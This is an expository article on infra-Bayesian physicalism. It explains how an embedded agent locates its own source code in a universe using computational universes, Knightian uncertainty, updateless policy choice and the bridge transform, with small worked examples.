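# The agent's own source code in infra-Bayesian physicalism

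## Background: an agent that is part of the world it models

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. Its hypotheses describe the universe as a physicist would, without singling out any point of view. The agent finds its place by working out where in that universe its own program is running, and on what inputs. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory on 30 November 2021 in a post on the web forum LessWrong. Kosoy has since renamed it Formal Computational Realism.

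Infra-Bayesianism is a framework that Kosoy and Appel began to set out in 2020. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst. Later work added physicalism, in which the agent has no built-in boundary between itself and the world. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a post on a variant of the theory, connects it with the metaphysical view that whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe.

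Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, when she was interviewed for the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. She had worked in software engineering for over fifteen years, and in the mid-2010s had turned to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Appel also writes as Diffractor. The two have continued to work together on learning with sets of distributions, for instance in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025).

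Infra-Bayesian physicalism is an attempt to solve a problem that people at MIRI named naturalized induction. Induction is inference from past observations to future ones. According to *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, an early post on the subject, the difficulty is that the leading formal models of induction give a reasoner no way to treat its own computations as processes in the world.

### The cartesian agent and AIXI

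Most formal work on rational agents assumes that an agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Such an agent is called cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei can search for the presses that score best without having to think about himself.

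AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the ideal form of such an agent. Its possible environments are all the computer programs that read a sequence of actions and print a sequence of observations and rewards. A program of n bits starts with weight 1/2ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and shorter programs count for more, as Occam's razor recommends. AIXI discards programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen so far. For every possible plan, including how it would respond to later observations, it adds up the rewards that the remaining programs would print, each multiplied by its program's weight. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

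No computer can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as more a theory than an algorithm because it is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge on AIXI's choices but can never confirm that it has reached them. AIXI is still a very strong standard for cartesian agents. It is the most intelligent agent on the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which scores an agent by its rewards across many environments and gives simpler environments more weight.

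AIXI does not fit among its own hypotheses, however. They include only environments that a program can compute or at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when a world contains two such agents, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. Agents that a real computer could run have the same problem for a simpler reason. In an earlier interview with AXRP, Kosoy pointed out that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, and is therefore too big to fit inside any one of them. Yet the real world contains the agent, so the truth is not among its hypotheses. Learning theorists call this non-realizability, and the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning do not hold under it.

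In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most direct repair to AIXI, which is to let the agent predict its own actions by the same rule that predicts its observations. They proved that this rule can fail even in a very simple environment, where each observation repeats the last action. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the rule gives to the correct observations falls to zero. An adversary picks the actions in that proof, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them. A version of the rule that rescales the probabilities to add up to one does learn deterministic environments.

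Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI more favorably. It uses a special oracle to expand the hypotheses so that they can include agents of the same kind, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter set infra-Bayesian physicalism aside as a more extreme departure. This seems fair, because Kosoy and Appel change what a hypothesis is about.

### Bridge rules

A cartesian hypothesis has to predict what the agent will see, and a theory of physics does not do that by itself. Quantum field theory, for example, describes fields but does not state what a camera will register when it turns two degrees to the right. Turning it into a cartesian hypothesis requires bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the agent is, how the physical state there becomes its observations, and how its outputs become physical events. The physics may be short and elegant, but Kosoy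 told AXRP that the translation is "something monstrous".

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* gives a toy case in which the translation also affects prediction. An agent, Cai, believes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid. Tiles are black, white or grey and change by fixed laws. Cai perceives its four neighbours as patches of cyan, yellow or magenta, and has to guess both the laws and the colour code. One hypothesis has a simple code (black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta) but laws with several exceptions. Another has a single law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a more complicated code, in which a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they lead to different predictions about what it will see next.

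An agent that prefers simple hypotheses has to decide how much to penalize a hypothesis for a complicated bridge. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* warns that the penalties on physics and on bridges may be out of proportion. If the penalty on complicated bridges is too small, one can defend the hypothesis that the universe consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience.

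Kosoy illustrates the problem with an AI that watches the world through a camera. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel turns black. Under one hypothesis, physics carries on as before. Under a rival hypothesis, physics is ordinary as long as some pixel is lit, but the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes as soon as all of them are dark. No physicist would take the rival seriously, but a cartesian agent would, because "all pixels black" is a very short phrase in the language of observations. If the extra clause takes 10 bits, the rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing that happens before the towel lands can lower that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. Described from outside the agent, the same exception is very long, because it has to pick out one device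 from all the matter in the universe and define what counts as its pixels.

A bridge adds a fixed number of bits to a hypothesis. A learner like AIXI soon overcomes this addition when predicting, because the length of the true hypothesis limits its total prediction error. This limit is less reassuring for an agent that must act in order to learn. Suppose a lock has a password of n binary digits and gives a reward only for the correct one. The password takes n bits to describe but on the order of 2ⁿ attempts to find, which is about a million for 20 bits.

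A cartesian agent also cannot reason about its own origins. It defines everything in terms of its own actions and observations, so its hypotheses cannot describe what happened before its first observation, as Kosoy explained on AXRP. This means that no theory can gain credit with the agent by explaining how it came to exist. People, by contrast, count the theory of evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for it, and they can then use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. A cartesian agent's hypotheses have just as much difficulty expressing its destruction or a change to its program.

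### Two questions for an agent without a boundary

Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis describe the universe from outside, as a joint belief about physics and about what programs output. The agent knows its own source code and looks for where the universe runs it. If the universe runs that code on an input that records a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This removes the need for hand-made bridge rules, but it also loses two things that the cartesian picture supplied automatically.

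An agent's loss is the number it tries to keep low. (Kosoy and Appel minimize losses where others maximize rewards, but the two conventions are equivalent.) For a cartesian agent, the loss is naturally a function of the history, the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A hypothesis about the universe as a whole doesn't have this sequence among its basic ingredients. It has physical states, and these differ in kind between hypotheses. One hypothesis might have particles and another quantum fields, and a loss defined on arrangements of particles has no value in a universe of fields. Demski and Garrabrant list this as an open problem under the name "ontological crises". Kosoy and Appel define the loss on computations instead, so that it depends on what every program outputs and on which facts about those outputs the physical world settles.

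A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Alexei can compare policies by imagining himself at the controller, following each one. An agent inside the world has one program, and what that program does is a fact about the world, so it is unclear what "if I followed policy π" means when π is a different policy. Demski and Garrabrant show how conditional probability can fail to answer this question. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent knows that it will not take the action, that probability is zero, and the formula gives 0/0.

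Replacing probability with logic does not solve the problem. In one example, a program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill brings more, it takes the $5 bill. Suppose there is such a proof, and it concludes that taking the $10 bill brings nothing. The program will then take the $5 bill, which makes "the program takes the $10 bill" false. In logic a false statement implies anything, including that the program gets nothing, so the proof would make its own conclusion true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that, because of this circularity, the proof does exist. A program that searches for long enough will therefore find it and take the $5 bill.

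### Knightian uncertainty and worst-case loss

The agent therefore has to leave its own choices open in its model, along with much of a universe that is too large for it to describe. Kosoy and Appel do this with Knightian uncertainty, which they represent as a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to the members of the set. The agent judges each option by the distribution in the set that is worst for that option. The idea is older than their work. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex (convex means that it contains every mixture of its members). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms about preferences.

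In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) explains the rule with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red as much as one that pays $100 on black from the same urn, but they value bets on the second urn less. No single probability distribution explains this, because the values of the red and black bets on each urn would have to add up to $100.

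A set of distributions does explain why people prefer the first urn. Suppose the chance of drawing red from the second urn can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and failing to win counts as a loss of 100. The expected loss of a bet on either colour is then 100 times the chance of drawing the other colour, which is 60 at worst. Either bet on the first urn has an expected loss of 50, so an agent that minimizes its worst-case expected loss prefers the first urn. If only the second urn is available, the agent should toss a fair coin to pick the colour, because its expected loss is then 50 whatever the urn contains. An agent with a single distribution never gains by tossing a coin.

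The theory needs a slightly more general object than a set of distributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its probabilities may sum to less than one. For the second urn, 0.4 on red and 0.6 on black is a distribution, while 0.4 on red and 0.3 on black is a contribution that lies below it. An ultradistribution is a closed convex set of contributions that contains at least one full distribution and every contribution that lies below any of its members. Adding these smaller contributions to the urn example doesn't change the results, because reducing the probabilities cannot increase the expected loss.

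Contributions let the agent suppose that something is true. To suppose that the ball is red, the agent keeps only the members of its set that put nothing on black. This rules out every full distribution, because each puts at least 0.4 on black, but it leaves some contributions, the largest of which puts 0.6 on red and nothing anywhere else. Under this supposition, a bet on black has a worst-case expected loss of 60 and a bet on red has none. Kosoy described this step on AXRP, applied to a program's output instead of a ball's colour, as the basic building block of the theory's counterfactuals.

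Kosoy explained on AXRP why the agent does not simply average over the set, using the example of a world that is a string of bits. The even-numbered bits follow some law, and the odd-numbered bits follow nothing that the agent can describe. An agent that assigns the odd bits a definite distribution, and is wrong about it, can also fail to learn the law of the even bits. A set of distributions can specify the law of the even bits and leave the odd bits entirely open. The agent still uses ordinary probability, since it holds a prior over hypotheses of this kind and averages their worst cases.

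Such caution can reduce an agent's reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small, non-physicalist infra-Bayesian agent. The agent chose repeatedly between two levers, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds the better lever also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent started out believing that 1% were, the Bayesian's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian. With a correct prior, the Bayesian did as well as the infra-Bayesian. But when 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian knew it, its median shortfall against the best possible policy was 0.4, compared with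 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian. The worst-case rule is therefore useful only when the agent has no probabilities it can trust.

### Newcomb's problem and updateless decision theory

An agent's program may run in more than one place, for instance inside a machine that predicts what the agent will do. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and made famous by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Since the contents can no longer change, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, therefore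 recommends taking both. Yet agents who take only the opaque box tend to get $1,000,000, while those who take both tend to get $1,000. Whether this makes it rational to take one box is disputed. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which discusses a variant with two transparent boxes, grants that agents who take one box end up richer but holds that taking both is still the rational choice.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, recommends one-boxing. It holds that an agent should use its prior beliefs to choose the best overall policy and then follow it, rather than choose each action based on what it has learned by then. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a procedure that computes the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, and from then on returns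 what the best mapping gives. With a perfect predictor, the policy of taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $1,000. Even with an imperfect predictor, one-boxing has the higher expected value for these sums if the prediction is right more than 50.05% of the time. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is updateless in the sense that the agent chooses a policy in advance and uses later observations only as input to that policy.

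## The agent's program as an entry in a table of computations

To choose a policy in advance, the agent needs a model of the world in which its own program might return different actions. Kosoy and Appel provide one by letting the agent be uncertain about what programs output, as well as about the physical world. A programmer who has just written a long calculation is uncertain about its output in the same way. The code already determines the result, but the programmer has to run it to find out.

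### Computational universes

The theory starts with a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of symbols that they can output. Any input is already written into the program, so each program has a single output. A computational universe is a list that assigns one symbol to every program in R. Kosoy and Appel write y for such a list, y(r) for the output it assigns to program r, and Γ = Σᴿ for the set of all such lists. Ten programs that each output one bit give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 computational universes.

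If every program eventually stops, exactly one of these lists is correct, and the others contain mathematical errors. For example, if one of the ten programs tests whether 91 is prime, half of the 1,024 lists have it answer yes, although 91 = 7 × 13. Γ also includes lists in which two programs that perform the same calculation have different outputs. An agent with limited computing power cannot find every such error, so the theory starts with all the lists, and the agent's hypotheses can exclude some of them.

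This treatment avoids the trouble with the $5 and $10 bills because a false entry in a list of outputs implies nothing about the other entries unless a hypothesis links them. The agent can therefore consider a list in which its program does something it will not do, and the rest of the list still makes sense.

The agent can also check some entries. Kosoy and Appel assume that it has access to a computer that can run the programs in R. The agent might command the computer to run program r and then observe the output i. A destiny (a complete sequence of actions and observations) that contains this command and output is consistent only with computational universes in which y(r) = i. Kosoy and Appel leave the details of the computer open and assume only that some relation determines which destinies are consistent with which computational universes.

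They keep R finite for simplicity. Kosoy later found that the infinite case requires more than specifying which lists count as close to each other. In a January 2023 note, she proposed a richer structure, which she calls a profinite field space. When one set of lists is mapped to another, this structure requires each new entry to depend on only finitely many old ones, and each old entry to affect only finitely many new ones.

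Some programs never halt, such as one that counts upward until it finds an even prime larger than 2. Other cases are harder to recognize, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. The agent therefore has no general way to keep programs that never halt out of R. Kosoy told AXRP that this seemed at first to need attention but turned out not to matter. Every computational universe assigns an output to every program. If a program never halts, its output is made up, but the agent will never see evidence about it either way and so stays uncertain. Strictly speaking, there is no single correct list, because nothing determines the made-up entries.

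### How the agent's program enters the list

The agent's program, G, takes a history as input and returns an action. The programs in R have their inputs written in, so Kosoy and Appel cannot enter G itself. Instead, they enter a separate program, "run G on h", for every history h.

An action may also need more than one symbol. If programs output bits, for example, one output cannot distinguish more than two actions. For each history h, Kosoy and Appel use a tuple of M programs, written ⌜G(h)⌝. Each program outputs one symbol of a code for the action, and a decoder, dec, turns the M symbols into the action.

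Suppose that a robot can move forward, back, left or right. Two bits are enough, and the decoder might read 00 as forward, 01 as back, 10 as left and 11 as right. For each history, one program runs G and outputs the first bit of the resulting action's code, and another runs G and outputs the second bit. If a computational universe y assigns 1 to the first program and 0 to the second, then in y the robot moves left after that history. The general definition is

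G_y(h) = dec(a₁, …, a_M), where aᵢ = y(⌜G(h)⌝ᵢ).

This formula looks up M entries in the list y and decodes them rather than running G, so the result can differ from what G would do.

The theory has to assume that R contains all these programs, and there can be many. With two possible actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts three times has 21 possible histories: the empty one, four with one action and one observation, and 16 with two of each. An agent that acts ten times has 349,525. Many of these will never occur, and some record a past action that G would not have taken. G still returns an action when run on such a history, so these histories need entries too.

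### An agent in one of two rooms

A much smaller example shows how the theory works. An agent sees either a red room or a green room, raises its left or right arm, and does nothing else. (Kosoy and Appel define a history as beginning with an action, but the example omits this opening action because it makes no difference.) If Σ consists of the symbols "left" and "right", one program per room is enough, and its output needs no decoding. R then contains two programs, and Γ has 2² = 4 elements.

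| Computational universe | Output of G on the red room | Output of G on the green room |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | left | left |
| y₂ | left | right |
| y₃ | right | left |
| y₄ | right | right |

If G raises the left arm in the red room and the right arm in the green room, then y₂ is the correct list.

Each row of this table is also a policy, because the agent's own program is the only one in the table. The post *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* sets Γ up this way, but Γ usually covers more programs. Adding the program that tests whether 91 is prime would double the table to eight rows, with each policy appearing in two.

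### The code and three kinds of policy

G is the agent's source code, and G∗ is the policy that the code actually implements. In the example, G might be a thousand lines of planning software, while G∗ is the rule "left in the red room, right in the green room".

Different programs can implement the same policy. For example, adding to G a line that has no effect produces a new program, G′, with the same policy but its own entries in R. Some computational universes give G and G′ different outputs, and a hypothesis must exclude those universes for the agent to treat the two programs as equivalent. This could determine the agent's choice in a case like Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may be running a rewritten version of the agent's program. An agent that doesn't treat the two versions as equivalent would treat the prediction as independent of its choice.

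Having the text of G is also different from knowing G∗. The agent learns what G∗ does in the red room by finishing G's calculation there, and by then it has chosen its action.

G_y is the policy that the list y assigns to G. In y₂ it is the same as G∗, but in y₃ it is "right in the red room, left in the green room". The text of G is the same in all four rows. That text cannot produce the outputs in y₃, so y₃ is impossible, like a list in which 91 is prime, and the theory treats both impossibilities the same way.

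Finally, π stands for any policy that the agent is considering, such as "right in both rooms". The policy need not come from any program. To evaluate π, the agent keeps G fixed and considers computational universes in which G_y agrees with π, rather than imagining that it rewrites its code. The theory requires G_y and π to agree only on certain histories.

### How a program obtains its own code

To find its own entries in the list, the agent needs to know its source code. It may seem that no program could contain this, since a text that includes a complete quotation of itself would have to be longer than itself. Quining gets around the problem. The technique takes its name from the philosopher W. V. Quine, and Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, define a quine as a deterministic program that prints itself. An English instruction can do the same:

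Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks. This works because the quotation contains only half of the text, and the other half is directions for rebuilding the whole from the quotation.

A program can use the rebuilt text for other purposes than printing it. Suppose that programmers have written a decision procedure D, which takes the text of a program and a history and returns an action. They want an agent that runs D on its own text. They first write a template with a blank in it:

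Let t be [blank]. Fill the blank in t with a quoted copy of t, and call the result g. Run D on g and the history.

They then fill the blank with a quoted copy of the template, and the completed text is G. When G runs, t is the template, and filling its blank with a quoted copy of t reproduces G's source code. So g is that source code, and G(h) is whatever D returns given g and h. The recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, guarantees that such a program exists for every computable D.

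This makes access to source code a mild assumption for a program. The program has to include roughly a second copy of the template, but it does not need to inspect its memory or hardware. Earlier work on agents that choose by searching for proofs, like the program with the $5 and $10 bills, made the same assumption. The agent also does not have to predict itself, because once it has its own text, it can write down the program "run G on the red room" without running it, which is enough to identify the right column of the table.

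Quining is limited because the program gets its code by construction and not by observation. If a hardware fault changed an instruction outside the quotation, the program would still reconstruct the original text. By contrast, Chandra and colleagues describe a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that is repeatedly asked to guess its own source code and has to infer it. Humans arguably do not know their source code by either construction or inference.

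### What singles out the agent's code

Nothing in Γ marks the agent's programs as special. A computational universe assigns an output to "run G on the red room" just as it does to "test whether 91 is prime". The physical part of a hypothesis doesn't have to mention the agent either. In this sense, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* puts it, a physicalist agent "does not regard itself as inherently special".

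The agent's code has a special role only when the agent evaluates its options. Suppose two agents with different programs, G and G′, hold the same hypotheses about which physical states are possible and how these depend on the outputs of programs. When the first agent asks what would happen if it followed π, it considers the computational universes in which G behaves like π, while the second considers those in which G′ does. If both agents are selfish, their losses also differ, because each loss refers to the experiences of a different program. If both want only a third person, Alice, to be happy, they can have the same loss, which refers to Alice's program rather than their own.

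### Joining computations to physics

A physicalist hypothesis has two parts. The first is a finite set Φ of physical states, each describing a possible universe across all of space and time. The second is an ultradistribution Θ over pairs (y, x), where y ∈ Γ is a computational universe and x ∈ Φ is a physical state. In symbols, Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ), where □ stands for the set of ultradistributions. Γ is the same for every hypothesis, but Φ can differ.

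Θ has to be a belief about pairs because it must express how the two sides are related. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a screen shows 0 or 1. If the screen displays the program's output, the only possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the screen has nothing to do with the program, all four pairs are possible. In both cases the agent may be completely uncertain about both the program and the screen, so two separate beliefs could not express the difference. Kosoy calls this dependence entanglement (not in the quantum sense) and told AXRP that the theory cannot work without it.

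The dependence can also connect physics with mathematics more loosely. Soap bubbles are round because a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface area. A hypothesis can therefore link the shape of bubbles to the output of a program that searches for the shape with the least area. Under that hypothesis, an agent that looks at bubbles gets evidence about the program's output, even if it has never run the program.

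In the two-room example, suppose someone puts the agent in the red room and photographs it after it raises an arm. One print in ten comes out mirror-reversed, which makes a left arm look like a right arm. Φ has two elements, "the print shows a left arm" and "the print shows a right arm", and their probabilities depend on the computational universe.

| Computational universe | Red room | Green room | Print shows left | Print shows right |
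|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | left | left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| y₂ | left | right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| y₃ | right | left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| y₄ | right | right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The hypothesis gives definite probabilities for the print in each row but none for the rows themselves. Each choice of probabilities μ(y) for the four rows gives a distribution over the eight pairs, θ(y, x) = μ(y) × P(x | y), where P(x | y) is the probability of print x in row y. Θ contains all these distributions and all the smaller contributions. The highest probability that Θ allows for a print with a right arm is 0.9, reached when μ puts all its weight on y₃ and y₄.

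The probabilities of the print are the same in y₁ and y₂, although these rows differ in what G does in the green room. The probabilities change only with G's output for the red room. The theory uses this kind of difference between outputs to determine which programs the universe runs.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* builds a hypothesis of the same form from real physics. The hypothesis leaves the agent's policy completely open, to represent free will, and uses quantum mechanics to describe what happens under each policy. A physical state specifies a result for every possible measurement on the agent and its environment together. The Born rule, which gives the probabilities of measurement results in quantum mechanics, applies to each measurement separately, and the hypothesis does not restrict how the results of different measurements are correlated. If two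 measurements each have an even chance of coming out "yes", their results might always, sometimes or never agree.

The post considers only deterministic policies, in which each history leads to one action. An agent can still act at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on, because the coin can be part of the physical world. The agent's program then takes the result of the toss as an observation and responds to it in a fixed way.

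Nobody has to specify by hand which physical events correspond to which programs. The agent starts with a prior over many hypotheses, with different kinds of entanglement or none, and its observations determine which of them matter for its later choices. Kosoy thinks this prior should favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's does, but she and Appel did not define one. On AXRP she suggested adapting AIXI's construction by letting the programs that define hypotheses consult an oracle, with Knightian uncertainty about the oracle's answers.

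It is less clear that the theory needs Φ. The loss is defined on computations, so the agent discards the physical state before it evaluates anything. When a reader raised this point, Kosoy replied that a belief about Γ alone would not be enough, because it leaves out which facts about programs' outputs the physical world settles. She thought a belief about both Γ and the settled facts might be enough, but the agent would still need a good prior over such beliefs, and arguably the right one comes from hypotheses that are simple to describe in terms of physical states. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy defines hypotheses directly over computational universes and settled facts, and uses physical states only to construct them.

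## Finding where the program runs

A physicalist hypothesis links the outputs of programs to the state of the physical world, and this link is enough to work out which programs the universe runs. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, we can compare what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world if the output is 0 with what it predicts if the output is 1. If the two predictions differ, something in the world depends on the output, and the universe counts as running the program. If they are the same, the hypothesis gives no reason to think that the program runs anywhere. Kosoy told AXRP that when the predictions partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program.

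The test concerns a program's output, regardless of what produces it. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the product 7 × 9 as an example. A universe runs this calculation if someone enters it into a working calculator, does it in their head, or lays out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. If the shape of soap bubbles depends on the output of a program that searches for the least surface area, a universe with soap bubbles also runs that program, even if nobody has written the code.

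### The bridge transform

To make the test exact, Kosoy and Appel represent what the physical world determines about programs' outputs as a set α, called the manifest facts. This set contains every computational universe, or list of program outputs, that the physical world does not rule out. A program counts as realized if all the lists in α give it the same output.

In the two-room example, the lists y₁ to y₄ are left–left, left–right, right–left and right–right, with the red room first. If α = {y₁, y₂}, the physical world determines that G outputs "left" on the red room and leaves the green room open. If α = {y₂}, the world determines both outputs, and if α contains all four lists, it determines neither. If α = {y₁, y₄}, the world determines that the agent does the same thing in both rooms but not which arm it raises. Because of cases like this last one, α can express more than a list of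 the programs that the universe runs.

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ, which is a belief about pairs (y, x), and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ puts weight only on triples in which y ∈ α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ.

The first condition means that the physical world cannot rule out the correct list of outputs.

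The formula in the second condition is easiest to read from right to left. The function s replaces each list of outputs with some list, possibly the same one. The step (s × id)∗ applies s to the y in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. The step χ then deletes the weight on every triple whose new list lies outside α. Finally, pr drops α, leaving weights on pairs (y, x). The result must be one of the contributions that Θ already contained.

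This condition is based on the idea that if the physical world is compatible with several lists, exchanging one for another changes nothing physical. The hypothesis should therefore allow each of those lists alongside the same physical state. If it doesn't, the physical state carries information about which list is correct, and α is too large.

### The agent in the red room

Suppose again that someone puts the agent in the red room and photographs it after it raises an arm, but now the camera never makes a mistake. The hypothesis leaves the agent's policy completely open. It allows y₁ or y₂ with a print that shows a left arm, and y₃ or y₄ with a print that shows a right arm.

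Consider the triple in which y is y₁, the print shows a left arm, and α contains all four lists, so the physical world rules out none of them. Let s be the rule that turns every list into y₃. The new triple survives the deletion step because y₃ is in α, leaving y₃ with a left-arm print. In y₃ the agent raises its right arm in the red room, so the hypothesis does not allow this pair and the original triple fails.

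If α is instead {y₁, y₂}, the rule that turns every list into y₃ leads outside α, so the deletion step removes the result. A rule that turns y₁ into y₂ gives y₂ with a left-arm print, which the hypothesis allows, so this triple passes. The table shows the outcome for several choices of α when the print shows a left arm.

| Manifest facts α | Outputs that the physical world settles | Does Br(Θ) allow it? |
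|---|---|---|
| {y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄} | none | no |
| {y₁, y₃} | green room only | no |
| {y₁, y₂} | red room only | yes |
| {y₁} | both | yes |
| {y₂} | both | yes |

Only eight of the 64 triples that meet the first condition also meet the second, four for each print. In all eight, α determines G's output on the red room, so under this hypothesis the universe certainly runs G on the red room. It need not run G on the green room, because {y₁, y₂} does not determine that output.

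This is how the agent finds itself in the universe. "Run G on the red room" is the calculation that the agent performs when it sees a red room, so a universe that runs it is one in which the agent exists and sees red. Kosoy explained on AXRP that the inference also works in the other direction. An agent that sees a red room learns something about the true hypothesis, namely that under it the universe runs G on that input. The photograph is only a convenient trace, and a value stored in the robot's memory would do just as well if the physical states described it. (The theory also uses these realized inputs to decide where a supposed policy applies.)

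### An unreliable photograph

Now suppose that one print in ten again comes out mirror-reversed and that we leave out the green room, so the only program is G on the red room and Γ contains just "left" and "right". Leaving out a program this way is safe, since Kosoy (2021) proved in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that putting it back and filling in its actual output leaves the result for the remaining programs at least as definite as before.

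The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A left-arm print has probability 0.9 if G outputs "left" and 0.1 if G outputs "right", so the distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

For a single program with two possible outputs, about which the hypothesis is otherwise completely uncertain, Kosoy and Appel proved that

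upper probability that the universe does not run the program = 1 − total variation distance.

The upper probability is the highest probability that any member of Br(Θ) gives to the event. In the example it is 0.2. It would be 0 if the record were perfect, and 1 if the print showed each arm with equal probability regardless of what the agent did.

A record that is wrong 10% of the time leaves a 20% chance that the program does not run, because a print can be right by luck. The camera behaves like one that copies the arm 80% of the time and otherwise prints a left or right arm at random. Half of the random prints are right, so the record is right 80% + 10% = 90% of the time. The print depends on G only in the 80% of cases where the camera copies the arm.

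*Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* derives the figure from the second condition. The rule that turns every list into "right" takes all the weight on triples in which α leaves both outputs open and the print shows a left arm, and moves it to the pair of "right" and a left-arm print. The hypothesis allows at most 0.1 on that pair, so these triples have a weight of at most 0.1. By the same argument, the triples in which α leaves both outputs open and the print shows a right arm also have a weight of at most 0.1, so the total is at most 0.2. The total reaches 0.2 if G outputs "left", α leaves both outputs open on 0.1 of the weight for each print, and the remaining 0.8 is on a left-arm print with α = {left}.

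### What a hypothesis must leave open

The bridge transform gives useful answers only if the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about programs. Suppose the camera is perfect again, but the hypothesis is a single distribution that gives each of the four lists probability 1/4. If any weight on y₁ went to an α that also contained y₂, the rule that turns y₁ into y₂ would raise the probability of y₂ with a left-arm print above 1/4, which the hypothesis does not allow. Every full distribution in Br(Θ) must therefore pair each list with the set containing only that list. The universe would then count as running every program, including G on the green room. Kosoy gives this as a reason the theory cannot use ordinary Bayesian hypotheses.

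Something similar happens with any fact that a hypothesis takes for granted. If Θ allows only lists in which 91 is not prime, then α can contain only such lists too, and the universe counts as running the primality test even if nobody has ever carried it out. What the universe runs then seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel noticed this problem and offered a partial answer. The agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned that 91 is not prime, its memory is a physical trace of the fact. Another agent that knew of this memory would have to agree that the fact is manifest. They left open whether one can prove a general result of this kind, and without such a proof it is hard to call the manifest facts objective.

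The agent also has to apply the transform before it averages over its hypotheses. Suppose that under one hypothesis a screen shows a program's output, 0 or 1, and that under another it shows the opposite. Each hypothesis implies that the universe runs the program, because the screen depends on the output. But in an equal mixture of the two, the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the program outputs, so the dependence disappears. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and then average the results, weighted by the prior. This order is also necessary because hypotheses can have different sets of physical states.

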